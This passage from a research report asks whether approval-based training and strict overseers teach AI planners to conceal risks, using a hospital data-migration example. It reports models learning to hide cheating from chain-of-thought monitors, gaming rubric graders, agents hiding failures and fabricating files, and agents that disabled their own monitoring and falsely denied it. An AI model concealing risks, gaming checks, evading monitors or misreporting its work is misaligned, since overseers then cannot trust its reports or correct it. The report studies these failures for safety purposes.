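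The same formula shows why a planner can be easier to deal with than a person. Adams and Ferreira assume that a board can't simply punish a silent chief executive, who may not have known the facts. Punishing an honest employee for not knowing is unfair, and good employees may leave. A planner, unlike an employee, can't leave, and penalising it for missing a risk in files it could have read gives it a reason to look. The penalty may also teach it to list every conceivable risk, which makes the important ones harder to find. And if the planner can predict which proposals the head of IT will check, it can learn to disclose risks only in those, so the checks should be random.

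Training on short steps further changes the comparison with boards. The chief executive conceals information because the directors may later take over, and discloses it to get their advice later. MONA removes both incentives. If the planner submits a list of risks before the plan, a candid list loses none of its own reward when the plan then scores badly, and the head of IT can reward the list for being candid. This follows from MONA's theorem about incentives, but none of MONA's published experiments tested it. Submitting the list first also helps only if the head of IT can tell a thorough list from a padded one.

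The chief executive gets advice in return for candour, but a planner that writes only one proposal and receives a single score can only lose by disclosing a risk. Letting the planner revise its plan before the final score would restore some of the benefit of advice, because it could mention the untested rollback in the draft, then add a test and lose nothing. For that to work under MONA, the head of IT has to score the draft on how useful it is for producing a good plan, rather than on whether they would accept it as it stands. Rewarding the planner directly for each risk it discloses would have the same effect, if the overseer could set the reward correctly.

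Training can produce unravelling even if the planner doesn't reason about what its overseer will infer. If the head of IT always scores a missing answer about the rollback as though nobody had tested it, proposals that report a successful test will score higher, and training will make such reports more common. In the worst case, where the rollback is untested, the planner gets the same score for saying so as for staying silent, so training favours neither. Training will favour the admission only if it earns at least a slightly higher score than silence.

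There is some evidence that a learning system can learn to send informative messages without understanding the game it is playing. *The Algorithmic Advantage* (2026) simulates reinforcement learning algorithms that send messages to a receiver. When the sender and receiver wanted the same thing, even an algorithm that started out sending meaningless messages eventually learned very informative ones, and in the setting the paper plots, every run achieved at least 98% of the available benefit. But a learning schedule that nearly always led to full disclosure when their interests matched led to bad outcomes when their interests differed. A planner whose score falls when it admits a risk is in the case where interests differ.

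That result comes from simple algorithms, and language models behave differently. *Do LLMs Strategically Reveal, Conceal, and Infer Information?* (2025) had language models play a party game in which all but one of the players know a secret word. Those players have to show one another that they know the word without revealing it to the one who doesn't. The models gave away far too much, and in almost every pairing those who knew the word won less than 6% of games. The strongest model tested was GPT-5, which newer models have since overtaken. The models hadn't been trained to win the game, so the result mostly shows that language models don't start out skilled at concealing information. Training can change that, as it did for the loan model that learned to convey nationality through tone.

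*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) comes closest to the planner's situation. In it, an AI privately knows something about the quality of its proposals, and a human privately knows what they want. The AI decides whether to go ahead or ask, and the human decides whether to trust or override it. The hospital's planner likewise may not know whether the head of IT would rather lose a few hours to a rollback test or take the risk of skipping it. It then can't tell which facts would change the decision, so some of its omissions may be honest mistakes. The head of IT can prevent those mistakes by stating beforehand which risks would lead them to refuse a plan, but a planner that aims for approval then also learns which risks to hide.

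## What have experiments found when models are trained against strict evaluators?

A planner that would gain by hiding a risk can learn to hide it through training only if it happens to try leaving the risk out and the overseer misses the omission often enough. Several groups have trained language models against evaluators that penalise what a model reveals, or that grade its answers or plans against a list of requirements, and then measured what got past the evaluator.

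### Penalising a model for what its reasoning reveals

Many recent language models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. This text is roughly equivalent to the working notes that Shah thought a grader could read. Developers often use a second language model to monitor the reasoning for signs of cheating.

In March 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a reasoning model on programming tasks where it could cheat, and lowered its reward when a monitor found signs of cheating in its reasoning. A small amount of this training made the model more capable and better behaved. With more training, the model still cheated at a significant rate but no longer revealed its intentions in its reasoning. OpenAI has since had a policy of not grading a model's reasoning during training.

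The penalty works like the points that the hospital's planner loses for mentioning the untested rollback. But concealment may be easier to learn in proposals than in reasoning. A model needs its reasoning to solve the problem, so leaving part of it out may make the answer worse, while a planner can delete a sentence from a finished proposal without making the plan worse.

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, applied similar pressure to a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They trained it to pass programming tests that it could see while evading a monitor that read only its reasoning. They then ran its programs on hidden tests to check which ones worked. One version of the model cheated in 86.3% of its programs, and the monitor caught 1.4% of those.

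Anwar and colleagues picked this version because it concealed its cheating, so the figures don't show how often such training leads to concealment. They wanted a badly damaged model to test whether they could repair it. Their repair uses a different reward, which is higher when the reasoning makes the program that follows it easier to predict than the model's other attempts at the same problem do. The training concentrates on the least informative reasoning and uses no monitor, so the model has no particular monitor to evade.

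Researchers also tried limiting how much the model could change which programs it produces from a given piece of reasoning. Without this limit, a model could earn the reward by giving ordinary words a private meaning.

| Version of the model | Programs that cheat | Programs that work | Cheating the monitor caught | Other programs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to evade the monitor | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
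| After repair without the limit | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| After repair with the limit | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |

With the limit, the number of cheats the monitor misses falls from about 850 per thousand programs to about 170. The version without the limit cheats less, but about two thirds of its programs neither cheat nor work, and the monitor raises many more false alarms.

In the hospital, a reward of this kind could favour working notes that explain why a proposal leaves something out. It would do little about a planner that omits the rollback from every draft, because notes can't make a constant omission easier to predict.

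### Accidental grading in released models

Models that companies have released show less sign of concealment, although some were trained this way by mistake. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines an analysis by OpenAI, which had discovered that some of its graders could read the reasoning of the models they were scoring. This affected 1.5% of the training episodes in which GPT-5.4 Thinking was graded. Anthropic had made the same kind of mistake in 8% of reinforcement learning episodes for Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

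OpenAI found that giving graders access to the reasoning had no easily measurable effect on their scores. A general measure of how well monitors can detect misbehaviour from a model's reasoning also stayed fairly constant. OpenAI then deliberately graded reasoning in several experiments, nearly all of which affected more samples than the accidental grading had. The reasoning properties it checked did not change substantially.

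The Redwood reviewer mostly agreed, and said the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern that news of the mistake would otherwise have caused. The remaining concern is about rare statements. Suppose a model mentions a goal of gaining power in 0.1% of the affected episodes, and the grader marks it down only in those. The model could learn to stop mentioning the goal while the rest of its reasoning stayed as informative as before, so the general measure wouldn't fall. The reviewer put the chance that the training had suppressed any such statements at perhaps 3%.

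Proposals also rarely state that a rollback is untested. If a planner stopped mentioning only the risks that lead to rejection, a hospital that measured the average openness of its proposals could still get a reassuring result.

### Concealment without a penalty

Models can also become less open when nothing penalises openness. In MONA's loan experiment, the model hid nationality in the tone of its summaries even when it was mistakenly rewarded for mentioning nationality. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes work in which reinforcement learning made reasoning models rely more often on shortcuts, such as hints in their prompts, without a matching increase in how often they admitted this in their reasoning.

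Pressure to be brief can have a similar but milder effect. Anwar and colleagues trained a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, to give correct answers with shorter reasoning. Another model rated how complete and understandable the reasoning was, on a scale from 0 to 4. On a set of difficult science questions, the average rating fell from 3.79 to 3.48 after 200 training steps. The reward that had repaired the cheating model recovered 56% of this loss while keeping 80% of the reduction in length. The loss was small, but a hospital that limits its planner to one page should expect plans to omit some information, even if it never penalises the planner for admitting risks.

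Redwood Research notes that training on a model's answers can also affect its reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) raises the possibility of a slower effect across training runs. If developers use a monitor to find cheating and then patch the tasks that allowed it, they remove only the cheating that shows up in the reasoning. Over time, this could favour cheating that the reasoning doesn't mention, even if no single run rewards leaving it out.

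This makes it harder to say how much a penalty contributes to concealment. If a penalised model conceals 40% of its cheating, it might have concealed some of that without the penalty. An experiment on stricter standards therefore needs a comparison model trained the same way but without the stricter standard.

### Planners that learn from graded plans

The planners in published experiments mostly write research plans. Running every proposed study would be slow and expensive, so researchers train the planner on a grader's assessment of the plan, as in approval-based training.

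In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) took research goals from published papers. For each goal, one language model used the paper to write a rubric listing what a good plan must contain, and a second model cut it to the ten best items. The planner, a 30-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3, was given only the goal. A frozen copy of the same model graded its plans using the rubric. It awarded credit for an item only if the plan satisfied that item and the relevant part of the plan followed each of seven general guidelines, one of which was to have no overlooked flaws.

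The grader was no more capable than the planner, but it had information from the finished paper that the planner lacked. In the hospital, the overseer is the one missing information, because it hasn't read the maintenance log that the planner has read.

Goel and colleagues recruited 25 machine learning specialists to compare plans from the original and the trained planner for 100 research goals, with three experts on each goal and 45 minutes for each comparison. The experts preferred the trained planner's plan in 70% of comparisons, and for 31 of the 33 goals on which all three experts agreed. The average score rose from 7.31 out of 10 for the original planner to 7.89 for the trained one. The experts also considered 84% of the rubric items necessary for a good plan.

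This is the best evidence that approval-based training can improve the plans themselves and not only their scores from the training grader. But the experts only read the plans, and nobody carried them out. The experts expected the trained planner's plans to lead to better results in 73.4% of comparisons and found them more thorough in 72.5%, but they found them clearer to execute in only 43.7% and more feasible in only 36.4%. Training had made the plans more complicated, and Goel and colleagues think this is because the grader was poor at judging cost and effort.

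Goel and colleagues also found signs of gaming. Early runs produced much longer plans, partly because a longer plan is more likely to touch on every item, so they penalised plans of more than 750 words. After about 120 training steps, the planner's score from its own grader kept rising, but its score from a stronger model, Claude 4 Sonnet, no longer rose with it. Later plans contained more superfluous detail, which may have fooled the weaker grader. For their main results, including the 70% preference, Goel and colleagues used the version from step 100, before the scores diverged.

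Stopping early was possible because a better grader was available. Goel and colleagues note that developers training the most capable models have no stronger model to check with and would need human experts instead. An earlier result suggests that ordinary human raters would not be enough. Wen and colleagues found in 2024 that training on human ratings could raise the ratings without making answers more correct.

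Rubrics can also reward a planner for paraphrasing the user's request. *PaperGym* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found that between 11.9% and 34.1% of the criteria in existing datasets could be inferred from the question alone. Wang and colleagues cut this share to 3.7% by writing the questions from each paper's goals and background, and basing the reference answers for the rubrics on its methods and experiments. In three-way comparisons, a model trained on their data won 58.1% of the time, against 28.2% for the same model trained on an existing set of science rubrics.

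Language models graded the plans in the main tests of *PaperGym*, so the results don't show whether people would agree with the grades. But a checklist that rewards repeating the user's request has a practical fix. For example, if a hospital's request mentions a rollback and its checklist asks only whether the plan has one, a plan can earn the point by repeating the request. The checklist could instead ask for the date of the last rollback test, which isn't in the request.

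### How quickly a weak grader stops helping

Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, measured how far a planner improves before it starts to exploit its grader. They trained Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 to write thousand-word plans for the first experiment in an AI safety project. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, stood in for a human expert with limited time.

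Training directly on the expert's scores raised them by 18 points, which Ye and Benton treated as the most that training could achieve. When another copy of Haiku did the grading, the expert's scores rose at first, then fell within a few hundred training steps. At its best, this planner achieved 39% of the 18-point improvement. Ye and Benton could find that peak only by repeatedly asking the expert to check, and they found it hard to undo the damage once the planner had passed it.

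One solution was to keep retraining the grader on the expert's latest written comments. The planner then achieved the full improvement with about a tenth as many expert assessments. Revising the grader's instructions worked much less well, and in the Haiku setting it worked no better than leaving them unchanged.

For the hospital, this supports updating the overseer's judgement during training instead of writing one long checklist at the start, because a checklist written then can't include the tricks the planner develops later. But the expert here was a language model, and it had no information about a proposal that the planner couldn't also have had. Retraining a grader on the opinions of a head of IT who hasn't read the log would only teach it to miss the same risk.

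Developers can instead train a planner on predictions that someone could later check. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) describes a planner that proposes changes to a language model, such as a different architecture or training objective. A frozen model predicts how much each change would help, and that prediction is used as the planner's reward without anyone running the experiment. Researchers can measure the errors in this reward by running some of the proposals, which is much easier when a proposal needs a small training run than when it needs a hospital's patient records.

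### Better checking with everything else the same

The closest experiment to training against a stricter overseer varied the grader's quality and kept the rest of the training the same. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model to answer medical and science questions, using either a weak or a strong grader to check the answers against rubrics. The weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a panel of three leading models on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong grader, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92% of both.

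Mahmoud and colleagues measured exploitation by counting the criteria that an answer's grader newly marked as satisfied but the whole panel judged unsatisfied.

| Subject | Grader | Share of new credit that the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Medicine | Strong | Stayed between 15% and 21% |
| Science | Weak | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Science | Strong | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

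Training with the weak grader increasingly rewarded mistakes. With the strong grader, the share of undeserved credit showed no upward trend, and the model kept improving on a separate medical test until training ended. These results support using better checks, although the strong grader still made the same kinds of mistake, about one-seventh as many.

One common mistake, 34.6% of the total, was to credit something the answer didn't contain. These cases included claims that the grader inferred from context and claims that lacked a necessary qualification. For example, a grader might read that the hospital's plan includes a rollback and conclude that somebody has tested it.

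Better grading also couldn't make up for an incomplete rubric. In the medical training with the strong grader, panel members preferred the trained model's answers for 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers for 78.4% when they judged without it. Training had made answers more complete but longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for containing something, and less than 9% penalised errors or unwanted content.

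This imbalance is a problem for anyone who adds risk disclosure to a checklist. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that a model can meet a criterion for safety warnings by adding a standard disclaimer. A planner could likewise write that "all migrations carry some risk of data loss" and earn the point for discussing risks without mentioning the rollback.

The experiment used only language models as judges, and Mahmoud and colleagues ran each training setup only once. Their analysis of the rubrics shows that completeness rose as accuracy fell, but it doesn't prove that the rubrics caused the fall. They measured the quality of answers to questions, so the results don't show whether a stronger grader makes a planner admit more risks or fewer. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) offers a more direct way to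 study causes, which is to plant a known bias in the grader and watch when the model in training begins to exploit it.

### Agents that don't report their failures

Agents also hide things from the people they work for. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) took the idea of upward deception from research on organisations, where subordinates hide bad news from their superiors. They gave agents built on eleven language models 200 ordinary tasks, such as answering a question from a file, and broke a tool or removed information the agent needed, a problem that an honest agent would report.

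| What went wrong | How often agents hid it, on average | Lowest and highest rate among the models |
|---|---|---|
| The agent couldn't open the file | 62.5% | 27.5% and 97.5% |
| The file didn't contain the answer | 76.4% | 55% and 90% |
| The agent could open only a similar file and used that instead | 53.6% | 2.5% and 90% |
| The agent had no tool for downloading the file | 72.0% | 30% and 97.5% |
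| The file didn't exist | 60.7% | 0% and 82.5% |

In one case, an agent searched for the dose of a drug, recorded that it had found none, and then reported a specific dose with a plausible explanation. When a file they were supposed to download didn't exist, agents wrote a fake version and passed it off as the real one in 45% of cases. Guo and colleagues used a lenient standard, counting an agent as honest if it gave any hint that the content was invented.

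Telling the agents not to guess and to report problems reduced concealment in three of the models that had concealed the most, from 64% to 25%, from 83% to 50% and from 78% to 30%. OpenAI has tried a different approach, training models to confess their shortcomings in a separate output.

Concealment also fell, by between 22 and 40 percentage points in the three models, when Guo and colleagues removed requirements about the format of the answer, such as choosing from a list of options. A standard form at the hospital would reduce what a planner can gain from polish, but if it asks for the date of the last rollback test and has no place for "unknown", it may encourage the planner to invent a date. The form should make it as easy to admit not knowing as to give an answer.

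The study tested finished models and trained none, so it can't show where the behaviour came from. Guo and colleagues conjecture that training had rewarded answers that look helpful and complete, and that the agents treated error messages as minor problems. The models date from 2025 or earlier and are no longer the most capable. Results varied a lot between them. GPT-5 never hid that a file didn't exist, but when the download tool was missing, it hid this in 72.5% of cases.

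More recent agents have concealed things in real work. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI described two cases in a report updated on 20 October 2026. In one, on 3 October, an agent repairing software switched off automatic alerts to the company's security team. It had earlier been told not to send messages while searching the workplace chat, and took this as a reason to suppress the alerts.

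In the other case, which OpenAI discovered on 6 October, an agent moving a program to a new system removed the program's monitoring to match an example it was copying. It then falsely told the user that it hadn't removed the monitor. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) identifies the models as GPT-6.1 Sol in the first case and GPT-6 Astra in the second. OpenAI had seen several other cases of agents launching software with the monitoring switched off.

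Both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards, and both took routine instructions as permission to weaken them. OpenAI said this could be a "benign" kind of excessive persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation yet.

These cases don't show that approval-based training causes concealment. The reports don't establish which rewards, if any, led to the behaviour, and companies train such agents with several methods, including rewards for completing tasks. An agent trained only on results could also remove a monitor to get its work done. Whatever the cause, the false denial shows that the user can't rely on an agent's own account of what it did.

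### When the overseer gets tired

The approval standard can also slip without anyone deciding to lower it. In the position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that people who approve requests all day stop paying close attention. They may accept a plan because its explanation is fluent, when an alert reader would have asked questions. If developers then train the agent on those approvals, it learns to produce confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim, which makes careful reading even less likely.

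Mitchell and colleagues did not test this loop experimentally. The idea combines findings about human attention with the known tendency of models to exploit their raters, and it seems plausible. The loop would be hard to detect in the hospital's own records, because approval rates might rise either because the planner had improved or because the head of IT had stopped checking. To tell which, the hospital could have someone who is not tired reassess a random sample of old proposals. It could also keep unchecked approvals out of the training data.

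### Changing only the approval standard

None of these experiments raised only the approval standard and counted the risks that the planner disclosed. Baker and colleagues penalised evidence of cheating in a model's reasoning, which is close to penalising an admitted risk, but the model wasn't proposing a plan to an overseer. Mahmoud and colleagues changed how accurately a grader applied its criteria. Goel and colleagues made their grader stricter by telling it to list a plan's weaknesses before scoring it. This brought its scores closer to those of a stronger model, but the result is about the grader, not the planner's candour.

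It is unknown whether raising the approval standard is enough by itself to make a planner disclose fewer risks. Researchers could test this by giving several copies of one planner the same tasks, grader and page limit, and varying only how many points a plan loses for admitting a risk. They would put known risks in documents that the planner reads but the grader doesn't, such as a log showing that a rollback was never tested.

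The researchers would have to count the risks that remain in each plan but are missing from its proposal. If they counted only the risks each planner mentions, a safer planner could look more secretive, because a planner that adds a rollback test has one fewer risk to disclose.

In the earlier example, the head of IT had to catch one in three omissions to remove the incentive to omit risks under a lenient standard, and two in three under a strict one. If random checks in such a test catch half of all omissions, the theory predicts that training will favour disclosure under the lenient standard and omission under the strict one. If the planners instead disclosed their remaining risks equally often under both standards, either training rarely discovers the strategy of omitting risks or something else in the planners' training matters more than this reward.

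## Does requiring legible plans make them safer?

Approval training can teach a planner to leave out risks, and one proposed safeguard is to accept only plans that others can understand. In Drexler's open agency, the systems that carry out a plan must at least be able to interpret its description as actions. Drexler thinks people may be able to interpret it too, "with caveats", and he would consider a poorly explained plan a good candidate for rejection.

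Executors and overseers need different things from a plan. A script that moves a hospital's patient records can be precise enough for a server to run, but the head of IT may read it and still not know whether the records would survive a failure.

### Readable, checkable and binding plans

People who ask for a legible plan may want it to be readable, checkable or binding. A readable plan is clear and well organised, so the overseer can follow every sentence. The hospital's migration plan can be readable and still leave out the fact that nobody has tested the rollback.

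An overseer can catch false claims in a plan that gives enough detail to check them. For example, the planner would have to give the date and result of the last rollback test and say where the head of IT can find the record, rather than just claim that "a rollback is available."

A binding plan limits the executor to what the overseer approved. If something goes wrong on Sunday, no script or technician will improvise a repair that the head of IT hasn't seen.

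Definitions of legibility differ on whether a plan must be checkable or only readable. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses the word to mean explaining an agent's planning in terms people can understand. It treats auditability separately, as whether somebody can reconstruct what the agent did. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) distinguishes supervisors who understand an agent's decision from those who merely approve it. A readable plan is easy to approve, but supervisors usually need a checkable plan to understand whether it is safe.

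There is little evidence that readability alone protects an overseer. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people worked with an AI agent that wrote a step-by-step plan and then carried it out in a simulation of everyday tasks, such as booking flights. Letting people correct the plan and supervise the work could improve the results, but it did not help them judge when to trust the agent. He and colleagues think plausible plans may have misled the participants.

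Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, asked 214 people to review AI plans for writing tasks. Three of the five plans had a planted error, drawn from a list that included leaving out an essential step. People judged the flawed plans less accurately than the sound ones. Participants who first answered questions about each step's assumptions accepted the fewest flawed plans, but the difference from participants who got no questions wasn't statistically significant.

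*Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025) found that a plan's correctness affected people's trust more than explanations did. But a reviewer can't take a missing fact into account if nothing in the plan points to it.

### How a prover-verifier game works

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tried to train models to write checkable answers, using grade-school maths problems with known answers. They first trained a language model only to get the answers right. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions became longer and eventually almost unintelligible. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors judging these solutions as they did judging solutions from a less heavily trained model.

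The researchers then set up a game, played in rounds, between two models. The prover, a large language model, writes solutions. The verifier, a much smaller model, scores how likely each solution is to be correct. In the main experiment, the verifier used about a thousandth of the prover's training compute.

1. The prover writes many solutions, some of them wrong by accident. The verifier learns from the known answers to score correct solutions above incorrect ones.
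2. The prover then trains in two roles, which the researchers assign at random. In the helpful role, it earns reward for correct solutions that the verifier scores highly. In the sneaky role, it earns reward for incorrect solutions that the verifier scores highly.
3. The researchers add the new solutions to the verifier's training material, with each one labelled correct or incorrect, and train the verifier again from its starting point. It now learns from the tricks that fooled its predecessor.
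4. The prover also starts again and has to find new ways to convince the improved verifier.

To calculate the reward, the researchers take a batch of solutions to the same problem and subtract the batch's average verifier score from each solution's score. A solution that scores below average earns −1, whether its answer is right or wrong. A helpful solution that scores 0.8 above average earns 0.8 if its answer is right and −0.8 if it is wrong. For a sneaky solution, the last two signs are reversed.

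The game is meant to produce completeness and soundness. Completeness means that the helpful prover gives correct solutions and the verifier accepts them. Soundness means that the verifier rejects every incorrect solution, whichever prover of the same kind wrote it. Kirchner and colleagues prove that if provers could write any solution, a stable outcome in which the verifier commits to its strategy first would have both properties. Real models don't meet this condition, so the experiment tests how close they come.

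### What the game achieved

The verifiers became harder to fool. When the researchers trained separate sneaky provers to attack them, the provers needed more training to succeed against later verifiers. After the first round, no attack on a verifier a hundredth of the prover's size worked within 8,000 training steps. Some attacks kept working for several rounds when the verifier was a thousandth of the prover's size.

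The results depended on the relative sizes of the prover and verifier. When the verifier was ten thousand times smaller than the prover, training became unstable and produced poor solutions. When the two were the same size, the verifier did not become more robust, and the solutions were accurate but hard for people to judge. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a very small verifier may be unable to check the work at all, while a prover the same size as the verifier can predict its mistakes.

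The benefits carried over to paid human judges, who had 45 seconds for each solution and made 15,983 judgments in total. As the rounds went on, they assessed the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and quickly. By the end they did as well as they had with the original model's solutions, although the trained prover solved far more problems.

The judges also became worse at spotting the sneaky prover's errors. Its early solutions contained several obvious mistakes, while later ones might contain a single phrase wrongly turned into an equation. This result comes from a ten-person pilot that Kirchner and colleagues think may be flawed. If the result holds, it is a drawback of the method, because the helpful and sneaky provers are the same model given different instructions. A hospital that trained its planner this way would be relying on a model that had practiced making bad plans look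 good.

Making solutions checkable also reduced accuracy, an effect researchers call the legibility tax. The helpful prover solved about 60% of the problems, compared with 80% for the model trained only to be correct. Its accuracy improved half as much from training.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, avoided most of this loss by dividing the work between two models. The solver learns only to get answers right. The translator rewrites the solver's work in a form that a small verifier can check, and must keep the same answer. The solver got 57.0% of the test problems right, and the translator's versions got 56.9%. A single model trained on an ordinary prover-verifier game reached only 22.3%, though part of that gap may exist because it could not reason before writing its solution. Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the translations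 easier to check.

In the hospital, one system could plan the migration and another, the translator, could write the proposal. But a translator that faithfully presents the planner's work will do the same for a plan built on an untested rollback. Kim and Lee's reward handles this by penalising the translator for making the solver's wrong answers convincing, which requires the trainer to know which answers are wrong.

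### Does rewarding legibility reward persuasion?

Ordinary approval training can teach an agent to persuade, and Farquhar and colleagues warned that letting the agent argue for its action can make single-step hacking more likely. The prover-verifier game might seem to have the same problem, because the helpful prover gets more reward when the verifier finds its solution convincing.

The prover-verifier game partly addresses this problem. The helpful prover benefits from being convincing only when its solution is correct. The sneaky prover searches for convincing wrong solutions, and the verifier learns to reject them because they are labeled incorrect. Styles of argument that suit both right and wrong answers gradually stop convincing the verifier.

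Kirchner and colleagues also tried a version without roles, in which they rewarded the prover only for the verifier's score. This is closer to approval-based training with an overseer who learns from past mistakes. In each round they let the prover exploit the verifier until fewer than 20% of the prover's answers were correct, then used those solutions to train the next verifier. The verifiers became somewhat more robust, but people did not become significantly better at judging the solutions. The result for people comes from the same flawed pilot, so it is weak evidence that training a prover only to persuade doesn't make its solutions legible.

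The sneaky role doesn't always help either. When Kirchner and colleagues used a reward that put the correctness of the answer ahead of the verifier's score, the two roles developed clearly different styles, and the researchers think the verifier learned to recognise the style instead of the errors. Similarly, if a hospital trained a verifier on unsafe plans that were careless and safe plans that were tidy, the verifier would probably learn to trust tidy plans.

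### When nobody has the right answers

All of this depends on labels. A program can compare a maths answer with the known one, but migration plans have no known answers to compare against. If the hospital labelled plans by their results, a plan with an untested rollback would be labelled safe if the weekend went smoothly. If it asked experts who hadn't read the maintenance log, they would also label many proposals that omit the rollback as safe. The verifier would learn to accept these proposals, and the helpful planner would earn reward for writing them. The sneaky role would not prevent this, because training would treat the omission as correct.

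Kirchner and colleagues expect their method to be less useful where true answers are hard to collect. They suggest that legibility learned on problems with known answers might carry over to other problems, but they trained on a single dataset and did not test this.

The hospital case also differs from the maths problems because the head of IT lacks a fact, and explaining the rest of the plan more clearly does not supply it. In the maths problems, the verifier could see the whole problem and was limited only by its ability.

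Developers could create labels by writing complete records for imaginary hospitals, deciding which safeguards in each are untested, and giving the verifier those records. A sneaky planner would then practise hiding known flaws, and the verifier could learn to treat a missing test date as a fault. This would work for the kinds of flaw that the developers thought to plant.

Another approach makes acceptance depend less on the planner's argument. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes a procedure in which a person accepts a model's answer only because it passed checks that each have a limited chance of passing a false claim. If a check misses a false claim at most one time in five, three independent checks will all miss it less than 1% of the time. This works well against a planner that falsely reports a rollback test, but not against one that doesn't mention the rollback,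 unless the hospital requires every proposal to make a claim about it.

### Are more capable models harder to check?

Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, measured how much a strong model's written reasoning helps a weaker one. They gave small models progressively longer opening portions of a strong model's reasoning and asked them to finish the problem each time. Reasoning that skips steps gives the small model little help. The study covered 84,396 pieces of reasoning by 12 openly available models on mathematics, science and law-school logic questions.

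The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked eleventh out of twelve on this measure. More accurate models tended to be less helpful to weaker ones, with a correlation of −0.39. One exception was Kimi-K2-Thinking, which was among the three most accurate models and ranked first on this measure. A model can therefore be both accurate and legible, but training for correct answers doesn't ensure legibility.

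The measure also gave some indication of how well weak models could spot errors in mathematical and logical reasoning, but it was less useful for reasoning that depends on facts. The hospital's problem is factual. A reader can follow the arithmetic to check that copying the database fits into Friday night, but would need to check the records to find out whether anyone has run the rollback.

### Holding the executor to the plan

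Approving a plan achieves little if the executor does something else. AI agents now execute many plans and often depart from them. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) analysed users' reports of failed delegation and found that 11.5% described an agent leaving the expected course, such as a plan it had agreed with the user.

Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, had agents write plans for tasks on websites, in software repair and in a simulated household, then gave each agent its own plan as guidance. On three of the four sets of tasks, agents completed their planned steps in order in 12% to 45% of runs, depending on the model, and on the fourth they did so in 42% to 68%. When plans had more than ten steps, no model completed them in order in more than a third of runs on any set. The test was lenient because agents could take any extra actions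 between the planned steps.

Software can force an agent to keep to the structure of its plan. When Oota and colleagues did this, the success rate rose from 48% to 92% on the household tasks and from 36% to 44% in software repair. Part of the gain may not transfer to a hospital, because the approach that worked best on the household tasks carries out several plans and keeps the most promising attempt, and a hospital has only one set of live patient records.

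*Soteria* (2026) combines a plan format that software can verify, a check before anything runs, and enforcement while the agent works. It contrasts this with an earlier checker, VeriPlan, which handles only fixed sequences of steps without branches. A rollback is a branch because it runs only if something fails. According to the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), current methods can verify plans of about 5 to 30 actions in limited settings, but not plans of 50 to 500 or more actions in open-ended work. The hospital's weekend plan might fall within the smaller range.

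With such a system, the hospital could make a rule that the wards can't switch over until a rollback test has passed. The software would refuse a plan without the test and block the switch if the test failed. The head of IT would not need to know about the maintenance log, because the planner could no longer gain by leaving it out. But the software checks only the rules it has, so somebody has to think of this one first.

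A binding plan might also have stopped the OpenAI agent that removed a program's monitoring while moving the program to a new system, as long as the plan didn't list the removal.

Without good checks, though, binding the executor to the plan can make matters worse, because the executor will carry out an unsafe plan exactly as written. If the switch fails on Sunday and the rollback fails too, technicians who may do only what the plan lists have nothing left to try. The plan therefore needs points where the executor stops and asks for a decision, and a description of the state the records must be in before anyone stops.

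Rigid plans can also make agents fail at tasks they would otherwise solve. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) studied 21,120 runs of a coding agent that received its plan only as advice. Having the standard plan helped overall, and reminding the agent of it every five steps helped further. But agents did worse with an incomplete plan than with none. Each of the four models consistently solved between 4 and 16 of the 497 main problems only when it had no plan. In the cases the researchers inspected, the plan had required a test that reproduced the fault, and the agent wrote a faulty test and then kept failing. The agents may have seen some of the solutions during training, so these successes don't prove that the plan was at fault.

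### Good plans that nobody can explain

An overseer who accepts only checkable plans will reject some sound ones. Kirchner and colleagues note that some judgments are hard to put into words, such as how a person recognises a face. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that agents may plan and coordinate more efficiently in compressed formats that people can't read. An overseer who demanded an explanation would also reject a planner's equivalent of AlphaGo's move 37, a strong move that expert commentators at first took for a mistake.

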